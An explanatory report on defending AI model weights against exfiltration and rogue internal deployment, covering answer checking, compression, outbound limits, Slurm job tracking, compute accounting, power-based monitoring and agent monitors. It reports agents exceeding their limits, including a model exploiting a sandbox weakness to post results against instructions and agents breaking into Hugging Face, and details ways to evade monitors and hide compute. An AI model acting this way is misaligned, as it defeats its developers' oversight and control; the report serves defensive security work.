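An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only where more than one token is plausible. They can hide one bit by choosing between two plausible tokens, while a free choice from the model's whole vocabulary would carry about 16 bits. In the paper's experiments, only about 2% of positions left any real choice.

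The sample can be a tiny part of the traffic. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, checking about 460 random messages gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. At 2 kilobytes per message, a provider that sends out 1 TB of text a day sends 500 million messages.

The researchers tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the March 2026 version of the paper reports that an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data, which would make a theft more than 200 times slower. This figure counts every choice the checker would accept, so a real attacker would probably achieve less.

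The paper illustrates this with a 1 TB model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, where checking extends the theft from about one day to more than 200. These figures work only if "Gb" means gigabytes, which is probably what the researchers meant, because they assume 1 TB of text a day elsewhere in the paper. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 GB, so the theft would take eight days without checking and more than 1,600 with it.

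The paper also gives two different false-alarm rates, below 10⁻² (1%) in its abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its introduction. For 500-token answers, a 1% rate means about five false alarms per answer, and a 0.01% rate means about one in every 20 answers. A company would need to know which rate is right before it blocked suspicious answers automatically.

A commercial service might also give an attacker more room than these tests suggest, because the more its answers vary without any attack, the more data an attacker can hide in the variation. The researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and found that the text branched at about 5% of points. When they ran a Llama model on their own machines, the text branched at only 0.2% of points.

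The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the records, take over the checking server, or predict which answers the server will sample. It also assumes that the attacker has no other channel, such as message timing. The system detects hidden data only after it has been sent, unless the company holds back answers until they pass the check.

The check shows whether the text really came from the model, but the paper says it offers no protection if revealing the weights is part of the model's intended behavior. This matters for AI agents because an agent that can read a weights file might load pieces of it into its context and repeat them in its answers. A re-run with the same context would probably give the same text, so the answers would pass the check. Simpler filters could look for long strings of numbers or improbable text, but the paper notes that an attacker can evade them by encoding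 the data as ordinary words.

### How much compression helps the thief

The attacker can also make the file smaller. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* concludes that attackers could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, if they are willing to retrain the model after stealing it. The evidence for 16 is much stronger than the evidence for 100.

The main tests used two small models. The researchers compressed one, with 1.5 billion parameters, by a factor of about 14 (labeled 16 in the paper) and then retrained it. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At a factor of about 28, the score was 48.4%. The other model, with 7 billion parameters, fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, at a factor of only about 10. The researchers had retrained it on one-twentieth as much text, which may explain part of the difference.

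The researchers did not test either model at a compression factor of 100. The evidence for such high compression comes from larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters whose weights stayed close to the originals at a factor of 160. The researchers lacked the resources to evaluate that model fully, so they did not show that it would still work well. Their results suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, which would make limits on outbound data less effective, but a factor of 100 has not been established for a frontier model.

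Combining the two papers' results suggests that compression could greatly shorten the theft. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of traffic a day, checking the answers extends the theft from 1 day to 200. If the attacker first compresses the weights, the theft takes 12.5 days at a factor of 16 and 2 days at a factor of 100. A 3.6 TB model would take 720 days without compression, 45 days at a factor of 16, and about a week at a factor of 100.

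Compression therefore cancels much of the delay, but the checking is still useful. Without the checking, an attacker who compressed the 1 TB model by a factor of 16 could finish in an hour and a half. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* argues that a leak lasting days or weeks gives a security team time to step in, while one lasting months or years may leave the attacker with an outdated model. If the attacker compresses the model, the developer can no longer count on it going out of date before the leak finishes, and has to notice the theft in time to stop it.

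The type of output matters even more than compression. A page of text takes up very little space, while images, audio and especially video take up far more and give the attacker more places to hide data. The paper on compression assumes that an attacker could control up to 200,000 accounts and use up to a tenth of the data each receives. Putting its upper estimates into the formula for its 3.6 TB model gives these times:

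| What each user receives every day | Original weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, one image, 30 minutes of voice and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These times assume that nobody checks the answers and that a single server environment holds the weights and sends out every kind of output. The paper also assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day, however much data the attacker moves. An attacker limited to text would then have less than a 1% chance of getting all the original weights out undetected, and about an 83% chance with the compressed ones. Faster transfers would probably be easier to notice, as the researchers acknowledge.

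A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, sound and video. The servers that hold the language model's weights then need to send out only text, so the developer can set those servers' limit based on text alone. This doesn't protect the weights of the image or video models.

Developers could also try to make the weights harder to compress or piece together. The researchers trained a model to resist compression, but this raised the attacker's cost by only 3% to 10%. They also tested repeatedly rearranging the weights, an idea mentioned in Greenblatt's post. This doesn't change what the model does, but pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. The researchers found an easy way to recover a single layer, but recovering a whole model seemed much harder. They were more hopeful about forensic watermarks,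 which help trace stolen weights but do not slow the transfer.

### Limits that developers use or plan

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as "preliminary" and as more experimental than most of the company's other new security measures. Anthropic says its security systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is moving weights.

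The company did not claim that the first version could stop a determined thief. It expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for an attacker to get the weights out before being detected, even after compromising many of the company's other systems. To set up the limits, the company had to work out how data was leaving its network, which had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and saw the limits as a step toward that.

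The May 2025 report gives no number for its limit on outbound data, so outsiders cannot use the formula to estimate how long a theft would take. Anthropic has since also described limits on traffic between its own clusters.

Security researchers often describe such defenses using a scale from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarizes its five security levels, abbreviated SL, by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

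- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

The SL numbers don't correspond to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are a separate scale. The researchers who proposed checking answers hoped to help developers move from SL3 to SL4 and to lay some of the groundwork for SL5. They did not think the method could protect weights on its own, so they recommended combining it with limits on outbound data, tighter control of developers' tools, and a rule that inference servers may send messages only in response to incoming requests.

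*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of requirements for the highest security level. It mainly covers things that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

The standard takes a more physical approach. SL5 Task Force's *Open questions* refers to a requirement that companies use physical media, such as storage drives, for high-bandwidth transfers between enclaves (separately secured parts of their infrastructure). The network links between enclaves could then not carry bulk data such as a full set of weights. Greenblatt had suggested something similar for the connection to the outside world, using cables that are physically unable to carry data above a certain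 rate. An attacker might be able to raise a limit enforced by software by taking over that software, but could not raise a cable's maximum rate this way.

The SL5 Task Force says the requirement might severely restrict training across data centers in different places, or even rule it out. It has asked for analysis of whether long-distance network links could be made secure enough against nation-states to avoid these limits.

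### What the limits leave untouched

Physical theft bypasses the network, and the size of the weights does little to prevent it because a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes. Greenblatt's 25% estimate excluded attackers who get past physical security. He suggested building the data center with thick walls and a single entrance, scanning everyone who leaves, and having staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He acknowledged that someone might still smuggle out a storage device that a metal detector would miss.

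Rules that keep bulk data off the network might make physical theft somewhat easier, because staff would have to handle and transport more drives. Companies would need to protect those drives as carefully as the data center. Anthropic treats physical attacks as a separate threat, including breaking into offices to steal devices and coercing employees into helping.

The limits also do very little against a rogue internal deployment, the first remaining concern Greenblatt listed in the Redwood Research post. He considered such a deployment much less bad than losing the weights, but thought it could still cause huge problems. He guessed that a developer could make it hard to keep one running for long without detection.

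Ten thousand pages of plain text take up about 30 MB, or 3% of a daily limit of 1 GB, so a rogue copy of a model could exchange many messages with someone outside without coming close to the limit. A copy that worked only on the company's own systems might not send anything out.

An attacker could also use the developer's processors to train a smaller model that imitates the large one, and then send out the smaller model's weights. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many processors for some time. A limit on outbound data would not reveal the training, so the developer would have to notice the unexplained processor use.

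## Job tracking and compute accounting

To notice unexplained processor use, a developer has to know what its processors are supposed to be doing. Job tracking means recording who or what started each computing job, with what permission and which code. Compute accounting means checking that authorized jobs account for all the processor time used. This time is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work.

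### What a scheduler records

A researcher or an agent submitting a job to a scheduler such as Slurm specifies how many processors the job needs, how long it may run and which account to charge. Slurm checks the request against the company's limits and gives it a priority in the queue. It stops the job if it exceeds its time limit.

Slurm also keeps a record of the job. According to SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that displays these records, each record includes the user, the account, the command that submitted the job, the processors and machines assigned to it, its start and end times, and the energy it consumed. The energy figure is accurate only if the job had its machines to itself.

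None of the listed fields is meant for the version of the code. Slurm saves the submitted script only if an administrator has turned that option on. Even then, the script may just start a program stored elsewhere, in which case the saved copy would show the program's name but not what the program contained when the job ran. A company could write the version into the job's comment field, but Slurm has a command for editing comments afterward.

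A reviewer who relies on the default settings can also miss some runs. If a job went back into the queue and ran again under the same number, the command shows only the latest run unless the reviewer asks for duplicates. By default, it also shows only the jobs on one cluster.

### Tying a job to a person and a program

Slurm identifies a job's owner by user account. If an agent works through an employee's account, the records do not distinguish its jobs from the employee's own. The company could instead give each agent its own account and name an employee responsible for it. Anyone who found a strange job could then ask that employee whether they had wanted it.

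Signed code ties the job to a reviewed program. Once reviewers approve a program, the company cryptographically signs that exact version, and the cluster runs only code with a valid signature. An agent could not add its own loop to a signed training program, because changing even one character would invalidate the signature.

This works best for programs that rarely change, such as a company's main training code. A research agent may write many new scripts a day, and having a person approve each one would slow it down a lot. Some signed programs can also do work that nobody reviewed. The standard program for running Python code, for example, will run any script it receives, so the company has to check the script as well.

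### Do the GPU-hours add up?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses compute accounting as a way for countries to check that others are keeping to limits on AI development. For a company checking its own cluster, the calculation is:

*GPU-hours available = authorized jobs + idle time + faults and maintenance + unexplained remainder*

Slurm can produce a similar report. According to SchedMD's *sreport*, the manual for Slurm's reporting command, the report divides a cluster's time into time allocated to jobs, time lost to faults, planned downtime, idle time, and time when machines stood empty because the next job in the queue could not yet start. But Slurm defines idle time as whatever is left after the other categories, so the report has no unexplained remainder. If an agent started a program on a free machine without going through the queue, the report would count that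 time as idle.

The report also counts the GPUs that Slurm assigned to a job, whether or not the job used them. Slurm can separately measure how busy a job's GPUs were, but SchedMD says those measurements appear as zero in this report.

To find compute use that the scheduler's records don't explain, the company needs a measurement from another source, such as the power each GPU draws. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building meters into the chips to count clock cycles or other signs of activity. If a GPU is under heavy load while the scheduler lists it as idle, that time counts as unexplained.

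Some of the remainder will have innocent causes. For example, if staff take a GPU out of service while a job still holds it, Slurm counts the same time as both allocated and down. If the total then exceeds the cluster's capacity, Slurm reduces the downtime figure to bring the total back within it.

### An example with 10,000 GPUs

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs supplies 240,000 GPU-hours a day. Suppose the company's records and meters give these figures for one day:

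| Category | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized jobs | 200,400 | 83.5% |
| Idle time | 28,800 | 12% |
| Faults and maintenance | 8,400 | 3.5% |
| Unexplained remainder | 2,400 | 1% |
| Total | 240,000 | 100% |

If one copy of a large model needs 8 GPUs, running it for a day takes 192 GPU-hours. On a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs, if tracked jobs leave 1% of the day's GPU-hours unaccounted for, that is enough to run about twelve copies.

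A rogue deployment could be far smaller. In the Redwood Research essay on rogue deployments, Shlegeris described one limited to 10 GPUs for one hour, which is 0.004% of this cluster's daily supply. He thought it could still take thousands of unrestricted actions in sequence to look for a way to set up a longer-lasting deployment. That would require an action every second or two, so a model that reasons at length before acting might manage only hundreds, though that could still be enough if the agent already knew what it was looking for.

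At the other extreme, Shlegeris described an AI that has compromised the whole data center and uses most of its computing power without anyone noticing. On this cluster, that would be more than 120,000 GPU-hours a day, or fifty times the remainder. The AI could hide that much use only by falsifying the records or the measurements.

Between these extremes, the chance of noticing a theft depends on how much the remainder normally varies. Suppose it averages 2,400 GPU-hours a day with a standard deviation of 1,200. Twelve extra copies would add about 2,300 a day, which would put the average more than three standard errors above normal after three days. A single extra copy would add only 192, and the company would need almost a year of daily figures to reach three standard errors. This assumes that the daily errors are independent and that the company measured the normal level before the copy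 started, since otherwise the normal level would already include the copy's use.

The company can do much better by comparing the scheduler's records with measurements for each GPU. Ten GPUs are a tiny part of the cluster, but each would be busy for a full hour in which the scheduler listed it as idle, and this mismatch is detectable however large the cluster is. Slurm's utilization report is hourly at best, but the company can use the exact start and end times in Slurm's job records to make the comparison.

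This matters most on a cluster with a lot of idle time. A utilization report posted to Slurm's mailing list (*sreport syntax for TRES/GPU usage*) shows that jobs held one cluster's GPUs for only 50.36% of the time over about 13 months, and faults took up another 3.59%. AI companies probably keep their GPUs busier, since computing time is valuable to them.

### Work hidden inside an authorized job

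Even a GPU-by-GPU comparison fails if the agent uses processors that the company has already assigned to it. In the fine-tuning example from the Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris gave the agent an allowance of 100 GPU-hours. Suppose the fine-tuning needs only 80 GPU-hours and the agent uses the other 20 to run a rogue copy, which is enough for two and a half hours on 8 GPUs. The scheduler records a 100-GPU-hour job with the right owner and permission. The GPUs are busy when they should be, and the amount of unexplained compute does not change.

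The company could ask whether the fine-tuning should have taken 100 GPU-hours. One approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to assume that declared jobs ran efficiently, which would make any extra computing suspicious. But jobs often use extra computing for good reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of chips that repeat some calculations during training to save memory. A training run reported as 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. The stolen 20 GPU-hours would easily fit within a difference that large.

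The company would get a better estimate by re-running part of the job on machines the agent cannot reach and measuring how long it takes. This requires the exact code and data, which is another reason to record the code version.

To find an unauthorized scaffold that uses the shared inference server, the company would also have to count each job's queries and compare the total with the number the experiment should need.

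### What total energy use can reveal

Every calculation uses energy, so hidden work should raise a GPU's total energy use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a power meter could miss if whoever runs the GPU is trying to deceive it. They divided the energy into three parts:

*total energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead*

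The meter measures only total energy, and the energy per operation varies with the number format and the values being multiplied. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. Even when the declared work was known to use a 16-bit format, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A cheater could therefore do the declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation, let the inspector assume it used 2.19, and use the difference for hidden operations that take as little as 0.51 each.

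In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity. The energy saved on it would power hidden work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90 of the GPU's full capacity. Uncertainty about overhead adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because the hidden work can use an 8-bit format, which in theory runs twice as fast as the declared work's format. This is an upper limit that a real cheater might not reach. In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the GPU's capacity while keeping the total energy within what honest work could have used.

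The limit falls to 0.34 if the inspector can re-run the declared work and knows the GPU's clock speed. It falls to 0.059 if the inspector also has a better estimate of the overhead and can assume that the hidden work uses at least as much energy as the pieces of a language model that the researchers tested. That assumption seems reasonable for a rogue copy of a language model, and a developer can re-run its own jobs more easily than a foreign inspector could. But 0.059 is still almost 6% of a GPU, far more than the 1% remainder in the example. The researchers tested individual A100s and did not extend the calculation to a whole data center.

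### Recognizing what a job is doing

The pattern of a GPU's activity over time reveals more than its total energy use does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current to a single H200 GPU while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They trained a classifier to tell whether the GPU was training a model, running one (inference) or doing something else. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded measurements such as power, temperature and memory use once a second from counters built into nine types of Nvidia GPU.

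*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole data center and searched its readings for the rhythm of a large training run, which repeats about once a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded only the work that a GPU was supposed to do and flagged anything that looked different.

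| Study | Accuracy or false alarms | Success against hidden or disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accurate | Caught at least 99% for three of four disguises |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accurate | 43–87% for the hardest disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | Caught at least 87% of the best-hidden runs over a day |
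| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods |

These results are good, but all four studies looked for hidden training. A rogue deployment mostly runs a model (inference), and in Shlegeris's example it does so inside a job that is supposed to be training. Hidden inference may be harder to detect than hidden training because it uses about a third as much energy for the same amount of text, by Rahman and Tajdari's estimate. A fine-tuning job may also have good reasons to run inference, such as testing the model at intervals, so signs of inference would justify a closer look but prove little on their own.

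Kimpson's method seems the most suitable for finding a rogue copy because it doesn't need examples of forbidden work, but it does need recordings of every kind of permitted work. When he left the stage in which a model reads its prompt out of the recordings, the monitor flagged 100% of that activity. The monitor would probably raise constant alarms on a research cluster where agents keep trying new experiments. It should work better on inference servers or a long, standard training run, although Kimpson tested it on only one GPU and a very small model.

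An agent could also defeat this method by running unauthorized work while the company records what is normal. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 short recordings of permitted work. When he added 18 recordings of training to that set, the monitor missed all of the hidden training that most resembled permitted work and gave no sign of a problem. He recommends regularly testing the monitor with known forbidden work that closely resembles what it is supposed to catch.

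False alarms are a problem for every method on a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06% for their classifier, which usually examined 30 seconds of readings at a time. If that rate applied to every 30 seconds, 10,000 GPUs running only permitted inference would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson reduced false alarms by requiring at least three of five consecutive periods to look wrong. The resulting rate of one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would still mean about 27,000 a day across the cluster, though this rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. A company would have to combine these alarms with other evidence before sending anyone to investigate.

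Network traffic could provide some of that evidence. Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised training on several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time, partly because GPUs that train a model together exchange data in distinctive ways. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests taking measurements from network switches as well as chips. A rogue agent that sends commands to other machines would also create traffic that fine-tuning doesn't obviously require.

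### Records the agent cannot alter

None of these checks works if the agent can change the records or measurements. Rahman and Tajdari consider cheating by a cloud customer, who controls only their own programs, and by an operator, who controls all the software on the machine. An agent running an ordinary job has roughly the customer's control. If it breaks out of the job and takes over the machine, it has the operator's control and could report false readings.

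Rahman and Tajdari call for three protections against an operator. The monitor has to read the GPU's counters in a way that other software cannot interfere with. The hardware has to sign the readings so that nobody can replace them with old or invented ones. The machine also has to verify the monitoring program when it starts, in case someone has swapped it. A company can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring from outside the GPU, as Kimpson did with a probe on the power cable, because the agent's software cannot reach the probe.

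Job records need similar protection. The scheduler could copy each new record to a separate system that agents cannot access and that does not allow records to be changed or deleted. If an agent later edited the scheduler's database, the two sets of records would no longer match.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would issue verifiable receipts showing what data the AI chips processed and how. In Shlegeris's example, a sufficiently detailed receipt might show that a job approved for fine-tuning had also spent hours running the model as an agent. The paper acknowledges that it has not solved the problem of extra computing being disguised as another part of a job, such as training data.

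### Inspecting running jobs at random

The company can also inspect randomly chosen jobs while they run. An inspector, either a person or a trusted program, would compare the code in a machine's memory with the approved version and check which weights the job has loaded and where it is sending data.

How well random inspections work depends mainly on how long the rogue job lasts. Suppose the company inspects a random 1% of running jobs every hour, and inspectors always recognize a rogue job when they see one. The company would have a 1% chance of catching a rogue job that lasts an hour, a 21% chance of catching one that lasts a day, and a 99.9% chance of catching one that lasts 30 days. If inspectors recognized only half of the rogue jobs they inspected, the chance of catching the 30-day job would still be 97%.

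Shlegeris's one-hour job would therefore usually finish before anyone looked at it. To have even a 50% chance of catching it, the company would need to inspect half of its running jobs every hour. The company would have a better chance of stopping such a job before it starts, by requiring signed code or by having a monitor read the agent's actions. But if the job sets up a longer-lasting deployment, inspectors could find that deployment at any time while it runs.

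## Restricting what research agents can reach

To stop a short rogue job before it starts, a company can restrict the weights an agent can read, the programs it can run and the systems it can use. The same restrictions make exfiltration harder, because an agent cannot send out weights it cannot read.

### Putting the model behind a service

The most useful restriction is probably to keep weights off the execution servers and offer the model only through a monitored inference service. An agent trying to exfiltrate the weights then can't read them unless it breaks into the inference server or gets a change into the company's code. The restriction also rules out the form of rogue internal deployment in which the agent runs its own loop on weights it can already read. It doesn't stop an unauthorized scaffold, which needs only the model's answers, so the company has to monitor the queries.

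The company could extend this service to some experiments that need more than text. For fine-tuning, an agent could submit training data and settings to a reviewed program, which would train the model and send the new weights straight to the inference server. For research into a model's internal workings, the service could return the intermediate values the agent requests. The agent could use only the methods the service supports, so it would have to wait for someone to add any new training method. The company would also have to monitor the fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior.

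Redwood Research still expects some research to need weights on the execution server. If a small or old model is good enough for the experiment, the developer can put that model's weights on the server and keep its best model's weights behind the service.

### Approvals and credentials

Some projects will need the best model's weights, and the company has to decide who gets them. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access has to log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This system, called two-party authorization, makes it less likely that a thief who takes over one employee's account will reach the weights. It helps protect against both weight exfiltration and some forms of rogue internal deployment, because both involve getting access to the weights. Anthropic adds that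 limiting how long access lasts leaves it with less activity to monitor for attacks.

An agent can't plug in a security key, so it would have to deceive or persuade people to get access through this system. The approval requirement does not restrict an agent that gets the weights through an employee's approved project, or one that only needs to query the shared inference service.

Narrow credentials can limit what the agent does after the approval. Anthropic gives employees only the access their role requires. A company could give a research agent a credential that lets it read one set of weights and start jobs on at most eight processors until its task ends. An agent trying to exfiltrate weights could not use that credential to read other models' weights or write to outside storage. An agent attempting a rogue internal deployment could not use it to start larger jobs or log in to other services.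 A copy that is already running might continue after the credential expires, so the company would also have to end the agent's jobs then.

Exceptions can weaken all of these controls. Anthropic was still working to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses when it described the controls in May 2025.

### Permitted software and code changes

A company can also restrict which programs run on its machines. Anthropic says that allowing only approved software on employees' devices blocks less sophisticated malware, which a hacker might use to get into the network.

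Such a list is less useful on an execution server, because a research agent's job is to write new programs. The company could leave out tools that the agent's work doesn't need, such as software for running large models. This might prevent an accidental rogue deployment, but a capable agent could write a simple replacement.

Controls on code changes address a different step, an agent's attempt to alter the inference server or the scaffold. For code repositories that hold model weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on every change and extra reviews for some, and it names a team responsible for each critical part. A signature shows which account submitted a change, but a reviewer still has to notice that the change is harmful.

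Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but it may be a weaker check when another copy of Claude wrote the change, because whatever misleads one copy could mislead the other.

### Monitors on agents' actions

A company can use a weaker, trusted model to check each action an agent proposes. Redwood Research describes one arrangement in which the trusted model substitutes its own action for any that seems too dangerous. This may make the work worse at that step, but the agent can continue without waiting for a person.

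A monitor that looks at one action at a time can miss a plan that takes many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub.

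OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like this one. It then built a monitor that reviews the whole session so far to assess what the actions are leading to. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, then restored limited access.

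OpenAI expanded its monitoring again after its agents broke into the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

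An agent could therefore have up to an hour between detection and the pause. With an outbound limit of 1 GB a day, it could send out only about 40 MB in that time, a tiny fraction of the weights. But Shlegeris's example of a dangerous rogue internal deployment lasted just one hour. A monitor this fast complements a limit on outbound data well, but blocking the action in advance is much safer against rogue internal deployment.

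OpenAI had revised the system by late October, when it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that an AI reviewer checks internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at the end of each turn. An investigating agent then examines anything the reviewer flags and can reconstruct what happened. OpenAI has separate investigators for security incidents, which may need someone to intervene at once, and for alignment problems.

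These monitors can catch the early steps of either route, such as seeking access to weights, opening an outbound connection or starting a job. They would miss a copy running on local weights unless the company had also put a monitor on that machine.

OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A monitor that worked on one model may therefore not work on the next.

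### How the safeguards compare

The table rates each safeguard assuming it works as designed. A "strong" safeguard blocks a step the route normally requires. A "partial" one blocks only some versions of the route or improves the company's chance of noticing an attempt.

| Safeguard | Weight exfiltration | Rogue internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights off execution servers | Strong: the agent has no file to copy unless it compromises another server | Partial: rules out a loop on local weights, but not an unauthorized scaffold |
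| Monitored inference service | None: an agent can copy a weights file without querying the model | Partial: can reveal an unauthorized scaffold, but not a loop on local weights |
| Two-party authorization | Partial: obstructs an agent or thief acting alone, but not an agent on an approved project | Partial: has the same limits, and doesn't cover queries to the shared service |
| Narrow, expiring credentials | Partial: limit which weights and storage the agent can use | Partial: limit new jobs and access to other services, but not misuse of the agent's own processors |
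| Lists of permitted software | Partial: obstruct hackers more than agents | Partial: obstruct hackers more than agents, which need to run new code |
| Code review and signed changes | Partial: can stop a change that makes a server send out weights | Partial: can stop a change to a company service, but may not cover research code |
| Sandboxes and network isolation | Partial: cut off the internet, but agents have escaped from sandboxes | Partial: protect other machines, but not the processors the agent already has |
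| Monitors on agents' actions | Partial: may catch the attempt before the file leaves | Partial: may catch the attempt before the copy starts, but may not see the copy |
| Limits on outbound data | Strong: a low enough limit makes the transfer take years | None: the weights stay inside the data center |
| Checking answers for hidden data | Partial: slows theft through the model's answers only | None: a rogue copy has no need to hide data in answers to customers |
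| Physical security | Partial: makes it harder to carry out a storage drive | None: the agent already has code running inside |
| Job tracking and signed code | Partial: can block an unreviewed copying program or identify who started it | Partial: obstructs unauthorized jobs, but may miss work inside an authorized one |
| Compute accounting | None: copying a file takes almost no GPU time | Partial: can reveal unexplained processor use, but may miss work inside an authorized job |
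| Random inspection of running jobs | Partial: may reveal a slow transfer | Partial: likely to find a copy that runs for weeks, but not one that runs for an hour |

No single one of these safeguards is strong against rogue internal deployment, because each leaves at least one form of it open. A company that combines them by keeping weights off execution servers, monitoring queries to the inference service and reviewing changes to its services has a defense against all three forms. A strict limit on outbound data could be enough by itself to prevent exfiltration, except by someone who carries the weights out by hand.

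### What developers changed in 2026

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on frontier reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It did not monitor every training run or use of a model that involved tools. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access on research clusters. It restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

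OpenAI then required stronger sandboxes for code written by a model and for software that a model's output might compromise. It arranged its networks so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. Cutting off the internet obstructs exfiltration, and separating jobs hinders rogue internal deployment by making it harder for an agent to reach other processors or an internal service.

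The strictest rules applied to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. From August 7, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, including uses outside training and evaluation.

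In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve.

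The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. OpenAI recommended testing every service the model could contact and using versions of the model from partway through training to search for weaknesses in the sandboxes. It also recommended that developers store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them later, and use a live monitor that can alert someone on call and automatically pause a training run.

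However, the guidelines cover only RL training, not a model's later use by employees or customers. They don't cover a finished model that does research inside the company, even though it may have more access than a model in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also covers internally used models only "in some cases," for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's technical safeguards now extend further than either document. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

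By then OpenAI had also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes inside virtual machines, software-based computers that add a barrier between the training job and the physical machine, and it cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. OpenAI uses agents to test these barriers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* says their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI has concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

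Anthropic announced wider internal monitoring in its August post on alignment and security, but this monitoring reviews agents' actions only after they happen. OpenAI's monitors can pause an agent while it works, which gives them an advantage against a rogue deployment that needs only a few actions to start.

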